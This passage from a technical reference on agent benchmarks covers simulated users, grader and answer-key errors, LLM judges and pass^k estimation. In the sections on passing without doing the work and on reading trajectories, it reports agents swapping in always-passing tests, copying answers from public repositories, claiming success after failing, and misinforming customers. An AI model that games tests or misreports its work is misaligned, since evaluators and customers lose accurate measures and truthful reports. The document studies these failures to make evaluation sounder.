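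*Joi-Bench-Task* (2026) extends τ-Voice's simulated caller so that it can interrupt at a chosen moment, for example while a tool is running or after the agent has spoken a certain part of its reply. OpenAI's guide for developers recommends starting with single requests in synthetic speech, then replaying saved recordings, and only then introducing a simulated caller that can respond. A recording can be replayed exactly, but it won't contain an answer if the agent asks a new question.

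### The same tasks with people in four countries

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria play the customer in τ-bench retail tasks, always with GPT-4o as the agent.

The researchers first tested how much the choice of user model matters by running all 115 retail tasks three times with each of four user models. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the user, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi-K2-Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rates differ by almost 9 points even though the agent was the same. A company that switched to a newer user model between two tests could easily think its agent had improved. Sonnet 4.5 may have seen the tasks during training, and the researchers could not separate the effect of that from the effect of its being a more capable model.

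For the study with people, the researchers selected 18 tasks based on five earlier runs of the benchmark with GPT-4o as both agent and user. They took three tasks from each of six difficulty levels, ranging from no successes in the five runs to success in all five. Each participant tried four of the tasks in a chat window. The US participants were White speakers of Standard American English (SAE) and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), in three age groups. Participants elsewhere were all between 18 and 34. Each group had about 40 people, except for AAVE speakers aged 55 and over, of whom the researchers found only 22.

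The agent succeeded in 45.2% of conversations with US participants. Its average success rate with simulated users on the same 18 tasks was 50%, because of how the researchers chose the tasks. The simulation looks fairly accurate overall, but it was much less accurate at individual difficulty levels. On the tasks where the agent had always failed with simulated users, it succeeded with people 30.8% of the time. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, it succeeded with people only 39.0% of the time.

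Seshadri and colleagues summarize these gaps with an *expected calibration error*:

ECE = Σ<sub>i</sub> w<sub>i</sub> |s<sub>i</sub><sup>human</sup> − s<sub>i</sub><sup>simulated</sup>|

Here s<sub>i</sub> is the success rate at difficulty level i, and w<sub>i</sub> is the share of the human conversations at that level. Because the formula ignores the sign of each gap, overestimates and underestimates can't cancel out. The error for all US participants together was 15.1 percentage points.

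Some of the error at the extremes probably comes from how the tasks were selected. An agent that passes a task one time in five will still fail five runs in a row 33% of the time. The agent therefore probably failed every run of some "always failed" tasks by chance, and would have done better on them in new runs even with the same simulated user. The same reasoning applies to the tasks it always passed. Selection can't easily explain the drop from 60% to 39%, which is more worrying because there the simulation made the agent look better than it was.

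The results also differed between groups:

| Group | Agent's success rate | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| SAE, 35–54 | 52.2% | 11.3 |
| SAE, 55+ | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| AAVE, 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| AAVE, 35–54 | 39.9% | 21.6 |
| AAVE, 55+ | 33.4% | 20.5 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

Across all ages, the agent succeeded on 50.6% of SAE speakers' tasks and 39.4% of AAVE speakers' tasks. The gap remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was widest among people aged 55 and over, at nearly 19 percentage points, though that comparison includes the smallest group. The differences between countries were not significant. A test with a single simulated user gives one score for everybody, so it can't show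 that an agent works worse for some customers than others.

The conversations were similar in length, but simulated users were more polite. They used expressions such as "please" and "thank you" in 39.2% of their turns, compared with 19.9% for people. They also asked questions roughly twice as often.

The researchers then examined 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people, matched for difficulty. With simulated users, they blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of failures and the user alone for 40.0%. With people, they blamed the agent for 24.5% and the user for 62.2%. A developer who studied only the simulated failures would probably work on the agent's tool use, even though the more common problem with people was misunderstanding or partial answers.

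The human results are also imperfect evidence about customers. The participants were acting out someone else's order problem from a written description, and some of their mistakes may have come from misreading it. A real customer already knows which lamp she wants to return, but she can forget details that a participant has on the screen. The study shows that simulated users differ from people given the same instructions, but it doesn't measure how they differ from real customers.

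### Other comparisons with people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, with 451 people, 31 simulated users and all 165 original τ-bench tasks. Three separate groups of people did each task, so the researchers could also measure how much people differ from one another.

The User-Sim Index is the average of six scores from 0 to 100. Four describe the user's behavior: communication style, how much information the user gives at once, how the user asks for clarification, and how the user reacts to the agent's errors. The fifth is 100 minus the calibration error in points, and the sixth compares users' ratings of the agent after the conversation. Each feature of behavior, such as the share of polite turns, has one value for real users and one for simulated users. Its score is twice the smaller value divided by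 the sum of the two, times 100. The politeness figures from the four-country study would give a score of 2 × 19.9 / (19.9 + 39.2) × 100, or about 67.

The best simulated user, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. Simulated users were weakest on communication style, where no model in the published comparison scored above 61, against 87 for people. They gave complete information early and rarely objected when the agent made a mistake. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode" that raises the agent's success rate above what it achieves with people. *Lost in Simulation* found that agents succeeded less often with simulated users than with people on the hardest tasks, but its task selection makes the comparison least reliable for those tasks.

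Training a model to imitate users did not solve the problem. The four specialized models scored between 46.9 and 67.2. Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary model about as small as most of them, scored 69.5 with just a prompt, so size does not seem to explain their lower scores. More capable models were not reliably better at simulating users, except among OpenAI's GPT models.

Wang and Hu (October 2026) tried to reproduce a single human decision in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* An earlier experiment, Rel-A.I., had shown 50 people the start of an AI's answer and asked whether they would use the full answer or look it up themselves. It covered five subjects and three levels of expressed certainty, which gave 15 published reliance rates. For mathematics, people relied on the AI 90.1% of the time when it sounded certain and 14.6% when it sounded unsure.

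Some models gave almost the same answer regardless of the condition. The smallest one always chose to look the answer up. Phi-3.5-mini relied on the mathematics answers that expressed uncertainty 83.3% of the time. The most accurate model, Mistral Small, missed the human rates by 22.5 points on average.

The model also misjudged the differences between subjects, by 8.3 points on average. Wang and Hu estimate that a second group of 50 people would have been off by about 3.5 points, and assuming that the subject makes no difference would have been off by 4.6. The models they tested had at most 72 billion parameters and are older than the ones testers now use as simulated users. The task was also much simpler than a conversation. Even so, the result is evidence against assuming that a simulated user's errors cancel out when a tester compares two conditions.

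### How a user's mistake becomes the agent's failure

If the simulated passenger invents a booking code, the agent can't find the booking. If the passenger wrongly accepts the 7:15 pm flight, the agent books it. The grader checks only the final database, so it fails the run in both cases, regardless of who was at fault.

A simulated user's mistake can also help the agent. *SEATauBench* (2026), an adaptation of τ-bench to Southeast Asian languages, labels errors that wrongly helped the agent separately from those that hindered it. Jain and Sandhu found that the simulated user broke its instructions in some way in 24.4% of the agent's successful runs. Most breaches did not hurt the score, but when the user departed from its goal, the success rate fell by about 52 percentage points.

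The effect grows when a tester repeats runs. Suppose the agent succeeds with probability p when the user behaves correctly, and the user ruins a fraction e of all runs at random. The chance that all k runs succeed is then

pass^k = (p(1 − e))<sup>k</sup> = p<sup>k</sup>(1 − e)<sup>k</sup>

so the user multiplies the agent's true result by (1 − e)<sup>k</sup>. If e is 2%, a perfect agent scores 98% on one run, 82% on pass^10 and 67% on pass^20. If e is 10%, its pass^20 is 12%. The loss is smaller if the mistakes always occur in the same few tasks. In the extreme case where the user ruins every run of 2% of the tasks and no others, a perfect agent's pass^k stays at 98% for any k.

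Estimates of how often simulated users make consequential errors vary a lot. In the banking tasks of τ-Knowledge, Shi and colleagues had two people with customer service expertise check 194 conversations. They found user mistakes that could prevent success in four of them (2.1%). *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of the benchmark, used a language model as the judge instead. For one agent, it found user errors that affected the result in 23.9% of runs, even with the user model that the researchers eventually chose. The two studies differ in language, tasks and judge, so the gap can't be attributed to language alone.

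Thinkingbox has the largest audit, covering 19,390 replies by the simulated user in 9,157 conversations. Li and colleagues called a reply *ungrounded* if it contradicted the user's instructions or the conversation so far, or made an unsupported claim that could affect what the agent should do. Two language models judged each reply separately and debated any disagreements. They labeled 6.3% of the replies as ungrounded, and 9.8% of the conversations contained at least one.

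Two people then checked a sample of 120 replies without seeing the models' labels. Both agreed with all 60 "grounded" labels, but one agreed with only 32 of the 60 "ungrounded" labels and the other with only 30. If the sample were representative, about 3% of all replies would be confirmed errors, plus any the models had missed. But Li and colleagues warn that they didn't design the sample to estimate an overall rate. The audit also didn't count facts the user gave too early.

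The simulated user was always the same, but the rate of flagged replies depended heavily on the agent. It was 1.7% with Claude Opus 5 and 23.9% with GPT-5.2. Perhaps GPT-5.2 asked more often for details that weren't in the instructions, and the user made them up. The reviewers didn't check the rates for individual agents, so the true gap may be smaller. But if some agents cause more user errors than others, a tester can't assume that those errors lower every score equally.

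Claude Opus 5 passed 241 of the 507 tasks in all 20 runs, so fatal user errors must be rare in its runs on a large share of the tasks. If the simulated user had ruined 10% of runs at random, even a perfect agent would have passed all 20 runs on only about 62 tasks.

Simulated users can also make pass^k too high. Twenty runs with the same model and instructions are a bit like twenty calls from the same polite customer. The wording varies, though Thinkingbox's low temperature of 0.3 limits how much. An agent that handles all twenty may still fail with some of twenty different people.

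### What testers can do about it

Seshadri and colleagues recommend running a test with several user models, which shows how much the score depends on the simulated user. In Jain and Sandhu's comparison, GPT-5.5's average score ranged from 64.4% to 79.6% depending on the user model, and from 58.8% to 88.6% in the retail tasks alone. Each task had only one run per user model, so chance explains some of that range, but hardly all of it. The user models can also share a bias, such as being too polite, which averaging their scores would not remove. None of these studies shows that averaging brings the score closer to the result with people.

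Giving the simulated user a narrower role may help more. In *AppWorld-UL* (2026), an agent works in a set of simulated apps and asks the user for help when it finds a problem with the task. Across different user models, the agent's two main scores had standard deviations of only 2.2 and 1.4 points. This could be because the user mostly answers questions from a fixed set of facts, though the study didn't compare it with a freer user on the same tasks. Even if a narrower role makes scores steadier, it doesn't necessarily make them more realistic.

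Tools also constrain the simulated user, with mixed results. The share of faithful conversations ranged from 25% to 78% in the phone-support tasks, where the user has tools, and from 65% to 93% in retail, where it has none. Much of the difference comes from the user disclosing information early, which tools don't prevent.

Testers can use error audits to choose a better user model before the test. *J-tau* compared three candidates this way. Jain and Sandhu suggest setting a minimum level of faithfulness and using the cheapest model that meets it. In their data, Gemma-31B was faithful in 84.5% of conversations and cost under 2 cents per conversation, while Gemini-3.5-Flash reached 86.4% at about three times the cost. GPT-5.4-mini, which Thinkingbox uses, was the least faithful of the seven models at 59.9%, but Thinkingbox gives it a stricter prompt, so that figure doesn't directly apply there.

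Testers can also audit each run after it ends. EVA-Bench, a test for voice agents (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026), detects errors by the simulated caller and repeats those conversations before scoring. This removes some unfair failures, but its accuracy depends on the detector. If half of the flagged errors are false alarms, as in Thinkingbox's sample, the tester also throws away valid runs. And if the agent's confusing questions caused the caller's error, repeating the conversation gives the agent a second chance it wouldn't get with a customer.

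Ray and colleagues instead checked after the test who was responsible for the failures. Two people reviewed 91 failed voice runs and traced the first serious error to the simulated caller in 21% of one group of failures and 10% of another. These rates support their conclusion that most of the failures were real. The review doesn't show how many runs succeeded because the simulated caller was more patient than a person would be, which they list as a limitation.

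Calibration against people addresses that problem more directly, but the results so far are modest. Seshadri and colleagues report that telling the simulated user to be less polite reduced the calibration error for some of the groups with the largest gaps. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) goes further and adjusts the user model to match human users. On τ²-bench tasks with people, the agent succeeded 61% of the time, or 75% after the researchers excluded failures caused by the user or the environment. With the same exclusions, the agent succeeded 53% of the time with an unadjusted Llama 3.1 8B as the user and 43% to 46% with the calibrated version, which was further from the human result. An unadjusted GPT-5.4 Mini came much closer, at 81%.

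Making a simulated user more human in one respect evidently doesn't guarantee that the agent will succeed as often with it as with people. A company that wants to forecast from simulated scores should have people do a sample of the same tasks, and compare the success rates overall, by difficulty and by group of speakers.

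## Deciding whether a run succeeded

A grader can accept a run that failed (a *false pass*) or reject a run that succeeded (a *false failure*). In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) had three experts review 496 runs from four tests of tool use, and the experts disagreed with the official grade in 92 of them, or 18.5%. In τ²-bench's retail tasks, where the grader compares databases and checks the agent's reply, 11 of 112 grades were wrong (eight false failures and three false passes). In LiveMCPBench, which relies on an LLM judge, 29 of 95 were wrong. The audit used only one agent on each test, so the error rates could differ for other agents.

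### A good reply about the wrong booking

Suppose the airline has two customers called Ana Ruiz. The one in the chat has booking QX41T7, and the other has QX47T1. In one run, the agent searches by name and moves the wrong booking to Saturday. In another, it makes the same mistake and then moves the right booking too, but never changes the wrong one back. Both runs end with the same message: "You're now on Saturday's flight, landing at 4:50 pm. The change cost $60."

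| Grader | Only the stranger's booking moved | Both bookings moved |
|---|---|---|
| Reply must contain "4:50" and "$60" | Pass | Pass |
| LLM judge that reads only the conversation | Pass | Pass |
| Agent must call the right tools, with any arguments | Pass | Pass |
| Agent must call the right tools with the right arguments | Fail | Pass |
| Checks on booking QX41T7 | Fail | Pass |
| Check that no other booking changed | Fail | Fail |
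| Comparison of the whole database with a target | Fail | Fail |
| LLM judge that also reads the tool calls | Fail, if it compares the booking codes | Fail, if it compares the booking codes |

If the agent moves a stranger's booking along with Ana's, Ana has what she asked for and no reason to complain, and the stranger doesn't find out until they get to the airport. A grader that checks only for the requested change will pass this run, so testers compare whole databases where they can.

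### Databases, checks and side effects

A comparison with a target database accepts any run that ends in the right state, whatever the agent told the customer. If the agent correctly changes Ana's flight but promises her a refund that the airline doesn't give, the database still matches the target and the run passes. The comparison also rejects good runs that end in a different but acceptable state. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a τ-bench booking that could reasonably include either no checked bags or three free ones, but the grader accepted only the version without bags. In BFCL, a test of tool calls, Vaghasiya and colleagues found runs that failed because of punctuation or because of data unrelated to the request.

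Instead of a single target, a tester can write a list of conditions. Li and colleagues define the verdict in Thinkingbox as

V(x, ρ) = c<sub>1</sub>(s<sub>T</sub>, e, ρ) × c<sub>2</sub>(s<sub>T</sub>, e, ρ) × … × c<sub>m</sub>(s<sub>T</sub>, e, ρ)

where x is the task, s<sub>T</sub> is the final state, e is the list of side effects and ρ is the trajectory. Each check c gives 1 or 0, so a single failed check fails the run. Conditions can allow several good outcomes, such as any Saturday flight that lands before 6 pm. But they accept any damage that nobody thought to check for, and false failures add up. If a task has eight checks and each wrongly rejects 1% of good runs, independently of the others, the grader rejects about 8% of good runs.

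A check can also measure the wrong thing. CVE-Bench tests whether agents can exploit security holes in websites. One kind of attack uses the SLEEP command to make the database pause, and the grader looked for that word in the database's log. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) points out that the word appears in the log even if the database never executes the command. The check overestimated agents' performance by 32.5 percentage points.

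*Agent-Diff* (2026), a test with workplace software, looks for side effects by comparing the data before and after each run. The method misses anything outside the data it compares, such as an email to the wrong person if the simulation has no mailbox. It can also reject harmless extras, such as a sensible note the agent adds to the customer's file. The tester can set the grader to ignore notes, but then it will also ignore a note that contains someone's card number.

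### Required statements and reference actions

Some tasks ask for information, so the database can't show whether the agent succeeded. The simplest grader searches the reply for a required piece of text. A search for "$60" accepts "the fee is not $60", and it also accepts a reply that lists every possible answer. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could pass some τ-bench tasks by sending the customer the entire database, but only 2% of airline tasks and 3.6% of retail tasks.

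The required text may itself be wrong. In one τ²-bench task, a customer cancels two flight reservations and asks what her other upcoming flights cost. Two reservations remain, at $402 and $306, and the agent correctly answered $708. It had also made all five expected tool calls and left the database in the right state. But the grader was looking for "1628", a total that included reservations she was cancelling, so the run failed. (Vaghasiya and colleagues list this as a retail task, although it is plainly about flights.)

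A grader can instead compare the agent's tool calls with a reference sequence. This works well when a task has only one sensible solution. Otherwise it rejects agents that take a different route, such as looking up a customer by email address instead of name. It also accepts runs where the agent makes the right calls and then tells the customer something false. τ-bench carries out its reference actions on a fresh database and compares only the resulting data with the data from the agent's run, so an extra search doesn't make a run fail.

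### LLM judges and their rubrics

A tester who can't write a check in code can give an LLM judge a *rubric*, a list of criteria for success. The judge can accept unusual solutions and different wordings, and it can assess qualities such as tone. It typically passes a failed run when it relies on the agent's own account. Some questions in WebArena, a test of web-browsing agents, have no answer, and Zhu and colleagues found that WebArena's judge accepted empty replies to them as correct.

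False failures often come from the rubric. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents a judge for agents that work through a screen, and estimates that better rubrics accounted for about half of the judge's improvement. When a language model writes the rubric, it often adds requirements that the user never stated. Criteria can also overlap, so that an agent that picks the wrong product loses points again for the wrong price and the wrong delivery date. If the same model call writes the rubric and scores the run, the criteria tend to fit whatever the agent did. Rosset and colleagues therefore have the model write the rubric from the task alone. A separate step checks for extras the user didn't request, such as a warranty in the shopping cart, because no rubric can list everything an agent might do wrong.

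LiveMCPBench has a model write new criteria every time it grades a task. Vaghasiya and colleagues ran its 95 tasks 23 times with the same agent, and the score ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%. Some of this variation comes from the agent, which redid the tasks each time. To measure how much comes from the grading, they would have had to grade the same trajectories repeatedly.

Tool-Veritas uses code to check the facts and an LLM judge only for what code can't assess, such as whether the agent communicated clearly. The judge can't overrule a failed check. Experts agreed with 401 of the test's 420 grades, and the other 19 all wrongly marked a success as a failure. That is better than any of the four tests its developers audited, but they designed its tasks for this kind of grading, and many real tasks are harder to check with code.

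### How often judges agree with people

Testers validate a judge by having people grade some of the same runs. The share of matching grades can be misleading if nearly all runs succeed, so most studies also report Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>e</sub>)

Here p<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement, and p<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected by chance given how often each side passes a run. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of agents that work with images, one judge decides whether the simulated user behaved correctly. It agreed with a human reviewer on 77% of runs, but κ was only 0.14. The reviewer had passed 90 of the 100 runs, so a judge that passed everything would have agreed 90% of the time.

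People don't always agree with each other either. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), graduate students graded 931 runs on phones, and pairs of them agreed 88.4% of the time. In MM-ToolSandBox, the figure was 89.3%, with a κ of 0.78. Some judges now agree with people about as often. In *iOSWorld* (2026), another test of phone agents, the judge agreed with people on 89% of runs, with a κ of 0.77. On single criteria, it was too lenient 79 times and too strict 69 times, so its errors partly cancel out in an average score.

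Judges do better on narrow questions. In *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026), a judge that scored one subgoal at a time agreed with people at a κ between 0.84 and 0.92, though the researchers counted every case that people found ambiguous as agreement. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined whether agents that had failed a τ²-bench task claimed success in their last message. GPT-5 agreed with a human reviewer 83.5% of the time (κ = 0.71). A simple search for telltale phrases reached 91.5%, but the researchers had used that search to choose the sample and left out cases where its results were ambiguous, which probably raised its agreement rate.

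For reliability testing, the direction of a judge's errors matters as much as their number. The judge in MM-ToolSandBox passed only 2 of the 56 runs that most reviewers had failed, so its scores are more likely to be too low than too high. Older judges for web agents were much more lenient. In tests by Rosset and colleagues, WebVoyager wrongly passed at least 45% of failed runs and WebJudge at least 22%, compared with 1% to 8% for their own judge. Their judge also runs on a newer model, so its design may not explain the whole difference. WebVoyager had agreed with people 85% of the time in its original evaluation, so a judge that works well on one set of tasks may not work on another.

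Repeating runs magnifies the effect of these errors. False failures lower pass^k, as a simulated user's mistakes do. False passes make a poor agent look capable. If a judge passes 22% of failed runs at random, an agent that never succeeds will appear to succeed at least once in ten runs on 92% of tasks (1 − 0.78<sup>10</sup>).

### Passing without doing the work

Zhu and colleagues examined 17 popular agent benchmarks and drew up the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which has three parts. *Task validity* means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the task is supposed to test. *Outcome validity* means that the grader passes a run if and only if the agent succeeded. The third part covers reporting, such as whether the developers publish their code and admit known weaknesses. The researchers applied the checklist to ten of the benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity,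 seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting.

The best-known example is from τ-bench. In 38% of its airline tasks, the customer wants something the rules forbid, so the correct outcome is an unchanged database. An agent that sends empty replies passes all of these tasks. It scored higher than an agent based on GPT-4o, which passed 35%.

SWE-Lancer, a set of software jobs, kept its tests in a password-protected archive on the same machine as the agent. The agent could replace files in the archive without the password, so it could score 100% without doing any of the jobs by swapping in tests that always pass. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics chips, varied the values in its test inputs but never their shape, and it overestimated how often the code was correct by about 31 percentage points.

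Faults can also lower scores. OSWorld tests agents on real websites, and changes to those sites broke 13 of its 46 tasks for the Chrome browser. This lowered one agent's score on those 46 tasks by 28 points.

The checklist recommends keeping answers out of the agent's reach, clearing old data between tasks, measuring how accurate an LLM judge is, and looking for odd patterns in trial runs, such as agents that fail easy tasks. It also recommends an *oracle*, a program that carries out a known correct solution, as τ²-bench's task generator does. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), an audit of the coding test Terminal-Bench, adds that the oracle must pass reliably within the agents' limits on time and computing resources. An oracle can't detect an error that occurs in both the reference answer and the program that checks it, because the wrong answer passes the check. *Follow the Policy, Fail the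 Benchmark* (2026) traces errors of this kind.

### Wrong answers in τ-bench

Cuadron and colleagues at Amazon compared the answer key for τ-bench's airline tasks with the airline's written policy and found errors in 24 of the 50 tasks. In one, a passenger complains about a delay but doesn't want to change or cancel his flight. The policy allows compensation only after a change or cancellation, but the key required the agent to send him a $150 certificate, so an agent that followed the policy failed every run of this task. Other answers required the agent to charge for bags that should have been free, or to cancel a booking before the customer had agreed.

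Not all 24 errors would have led to wrong grades. In one task, Cuadron and colleagues removed flight searches from the list of correct actions, which shouldn't affect a grade based on comparing databases. But they also found that the simulated user's instructions were too vague in 31 of the 50 airline tasks and 53 of the 115 retail tasks.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result before learning of the Amazon audit. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, they report problems in 25 airline tasks. The answer key broke the airline's policy in nine, the instructions were ambiguous in eight, and the database or grading contained an error in the other eight. The two teams agreed on 20 faulty tasks and 21 sound ones, and disagreed on the other nine. Kirgis and colleagues consider five of the 26 tasks that passed the Amazon audit to be faulty, so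 the corrected version may still contain errors.

The faults changed which model ranked first. On the original airline tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded in 51.3% of runs, Qwen3-Thinking in 49.3% and GPT-5 in 45.3%. After Cuadron and colleagues corrected the key and clarified the instructions, GPT-5 rose from last place to first with 78.9%, ahead of Claude at 72.1% and Qwen at 58.5%.

### What a wrong key does to reliability figures

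Suppose an agent handles ten tasks correctly in every run and reports 95% confidence each time, but the answer key is wrong for five of them. The agent's measured pass^k is 50% for any k, when it should be 100%. More runs don't correct this, because the same five tasks are marked as failures each time. The agent looks like type A from the start of this reference, which can do some tasks and not others. It also looks badly overconfident, because its average confidence is 45 points above its measured success rate, when it is actually 5 points below its true success rate.

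This agent's measured consistency is perfect with or without the faulty tasks. For a less reliable agent, a wrong answer key can hide inconsistency. If the agent follows the policy in half its runs and makes a mistake different from the key's in the rest, the grader fails every run and the agent looks consistent. This may be why Rabanser and colleagues found that removing the faulty tasks made most agents look better calibrated but didn't reliably make them look more consistent.

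Kirgis and colleagues measured how removing faulty tasks changed pass^5 for 13 agents. The average was 20.8% on all 50 airline tasks and 40.0% on the 25 they considered sound, which implies an average of about 1.6% on the other 25. The researchers had looked for faults mainly in tasks that agents nearly always failed, and removing such tasks raises the score whether or not the answer key is wrong. But they also checked each task by hand, so most of the increase is probably due to real faults in the tasks.

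A grader that rewards inaction inflates reliability scores. An agent that does nothing behaves identically in every run, so if it passes 38% of the airline tasks once, its pass^5 would also be 38%, which is higher than the average for the 13 real agents.

### Reading the trajectories

The score alone can't show whether the agent or the answer key is wrong. Someone who reads the agent's trajectory in the delayed passenger task can see that it looked up the booking, applied the policy and correctly offered nothing. Kirgis and colleagues began with tasks that agents passed less than 5% of the time and tasks where more capable agents did worse than weaker ones. They then gave two language models the policy, the trajectory and the answer key. Each model was supposed to flag a failed run only if the agent had followed the policy and the user's instructions, and a fault in the task best explained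 the failure.

GPT-5 flagged 35 of the 50 tasks and missed two of the 25 that the researchers considered faulty. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33 and missed one. Roughly a third of the models' flags were false alarms, but they missed so few faulty tasks that their flags are useful for choosing which tasks a person should review. The faults reported in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026), which covered 168 tests, may also include false alarms. The paper reported major faults in 77 of the 225 tasks in a coding test called Aider Polyglot, but none in τ²-bench's 114 phone-support tasks, which a program had assembled and proved solvable.

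People who look closely at an error seem to agree fairly well on whether the agent or the test caused it. In *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026), an audit of a data engineering test, reviewers judged 50 errors this way with high agreement (κ = 0.85).

Successful runs also need to be read, because an agent can reach the correct answer by cheating. Kirgis and colleagues collected cases where web-browsing agents found a test's answers in a public repository and copied them, and where coding agents found the later fix for a bug in the project's version history. Their final answers were correct, so a grader that saw only those answers passed them. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) uses a separate agent to inspect every trajectory for such cheating.

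Trajectories also show differences between agents with similar scores. Kirgis and colleagues looked at 13 sound airline tasks in which the customer pushes the agent to break the rules. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had about the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo gave in roughly four times as often.

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, looked for what they call *corrupt success*, where the agent reaches the right final state but breaks a rule or misinforms the customer on the way. They had GPT-5 assess successful τ-bench runs by three agents on six criteria, such as whether the agent's statements about the policy were true. Depending on the agent and the type of task, 27% to 78% of the successes failed at least one criterion. When these runs were counted as failures, no agent's pass^4 was above 24%.

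Such a strict standard needs a very accurate judge. If GPT-5 wrongly reported a violation 5% of the time on each criterion, and these errors were independent, it would flag 26% of runs in which the agent did nothing wrong. That is close to the lowest rate Cao and colleagues found, but such errors couldn't explain the highest. They also examined 131 cases by hand and found that some of the problems were in the benchmark, including simulated users whose behavior led to accidental successes.

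The experts who worked with Vaghasiya and colleagues needed about 11 minutes to read each run. At that rate, reading one model's 10,140 runs in Thinkingbox would take more than 1,800 hours, so a tester has to choose which runs to read. Runs of tasks that agents nearly always fail are worth reading, and so are runs of tasks that a weak agent always passes, which may contain shortcuts.

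## Measuring success across repeated runs

Once a grader has marked every run, the tester has a list of passes and failures for each task, say 16 passes and 4 failures for Ana's flight change. Three metrics turn these results into a score. The same 20 runs can look very different depending on the metric, and two of the three are easy to miscalculate.

### What the three metrics measure

We assume for now that the agent has a fixed chance p of completing a particular task on any run, and that one run doesn't affect the next.

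| Metric | Chance that | Formula | Value for p = 0.8, k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | a single run succeeds | p | 80% |
| pass@k | at least one of k runs succeeds | 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup> | 99.97% |
| pass^k | all k runs succeed | p<sup>k</sup> | 32.8% |

The score for a whole benchmark is the average over its tasks. With k = 1, pass@k and pass^k both equal pass@1.

The relevant metric for a passenger who makes a request once and expects it to work is pass@1. The metric pass@k suits work where someone can throw away the bad attempts. Its standard estimate comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which used unit tests (small programs that check whether code works) to identify correct answers. An airline that gets the same request every day and wants the same result every time needs pass^k.

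pass^k is about repeating the *same* task. *AgentWorld* (2026), a framework for testing agents in simulation, explains a pass^8 of 2.2% as the chance that eight users in a row all have a good experience. That is only true if all eight bring the same task. If each passenger's request is a random draw from all the tasks, the chance that k in a row succeed is pass@1 to the power of k, which is usually much lower. An agent that always completes the same 80 of 100 tasks has a pass^10 of 80%, but ten passengers with randomly drawn requests will all get what they asked for only 11% of the time.

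### Estimating the metrics from a limited number of runs

The tester doesn't know p, only that the agent succeeded in s of N runs. The standard estimates work by counting groups of runs. C(N, k), read "N choose k", is the number of ways to pick k things out of N when the order doesn't matter. C(4, 2) is 6, for example, because there are six ways to pick two runs out of four. If k is larger than N, the value is zero. The estimates for one task are

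pass^k = C(s, k) / C(N, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(N − s, k) / C(N, k)

The first formula gives the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. In the second, C(N − s, k) is the number of groups with only failures, so subtracting their share from 1 gives the share of groups with at least one success.

With 16 successes in 20 runs and k = 5, there are 15,504 possible groups of five runs. Of these, 4,368 contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^5 is 4,368 / 15,504, or 0.282. Because only four runs failed, every group of five includes at least one success, and the estimate of pass@5 is exactly 1.

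A tempting shortcut is to take the observed success rate of 0.8 and raise it to the fifth power, which gives 0.328. To see where the two differ, write the first estimate as a product:

16/20 × 15/19 × 14/18 × 13/17 × 12/16 = 0.282

Each successful run leaves the pool once picked, so the next fraction is smaller. The shortcut uses 16/20 every time, as if each run were put back. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) point out in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that picking the same run twice doesn't give a new result.

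An agent with a true success rate of 80% has a pass^5 of 0.328, but the tester doesn't know the true rate. Such an agent will succeed 18 times in some batches of 20 runs and 14 times in others. The shortcut turns 18 successes into 0.590 and 14 into 0.168. Their average is 0.379, well above the true value, because the fifth power is *convex*, meaning that an increase in the observed success rate raises the result more than an equal decrease lowers it. Over all possible batches, the shortcut would average 0.368 for this agent. The counting estimate is *unbiased*, meaning that it would average exactly 0.328.

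With pass@k, the same effect applies to the failures, so the corresponding shortcut gives an estimate that is too low. In the 2021 paper, the estimate was still too low even with more than five times as many runs as k.

An unbiased estimate can still be far off in any one test, especially when k is close to N. *AgentWorld*'s 2.2% comes from an agent that succeeded in 8 of 10 runs. With k = 8, the ten runs form 45 possible groups of eight, and only one contains no failures. Seven successes would have given an estimate of zero, nine would have given 20%, and ten would have given 100%. If the agent's true success rate is 80%, its true pass^8 is about 17%, but ten runs are far too few to estimate that accurately.

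Testers also have to calculate the metrics for each task before averaging them. Suppose an agent moves Ana's flight in 20 of 20 runs but gets a baggage refund right in only 12 of 20. The estimates of pass^5 are 1 and 0.051, and their average is 0.526. Pooling the runs gives 32 successes in 40 and an estimate of 0.306, which would be appropriate only if the agent were equally reliable on both tasks. Whenever tasks differ in difficulty, pooling makes pass^k too low and pass@k too high.

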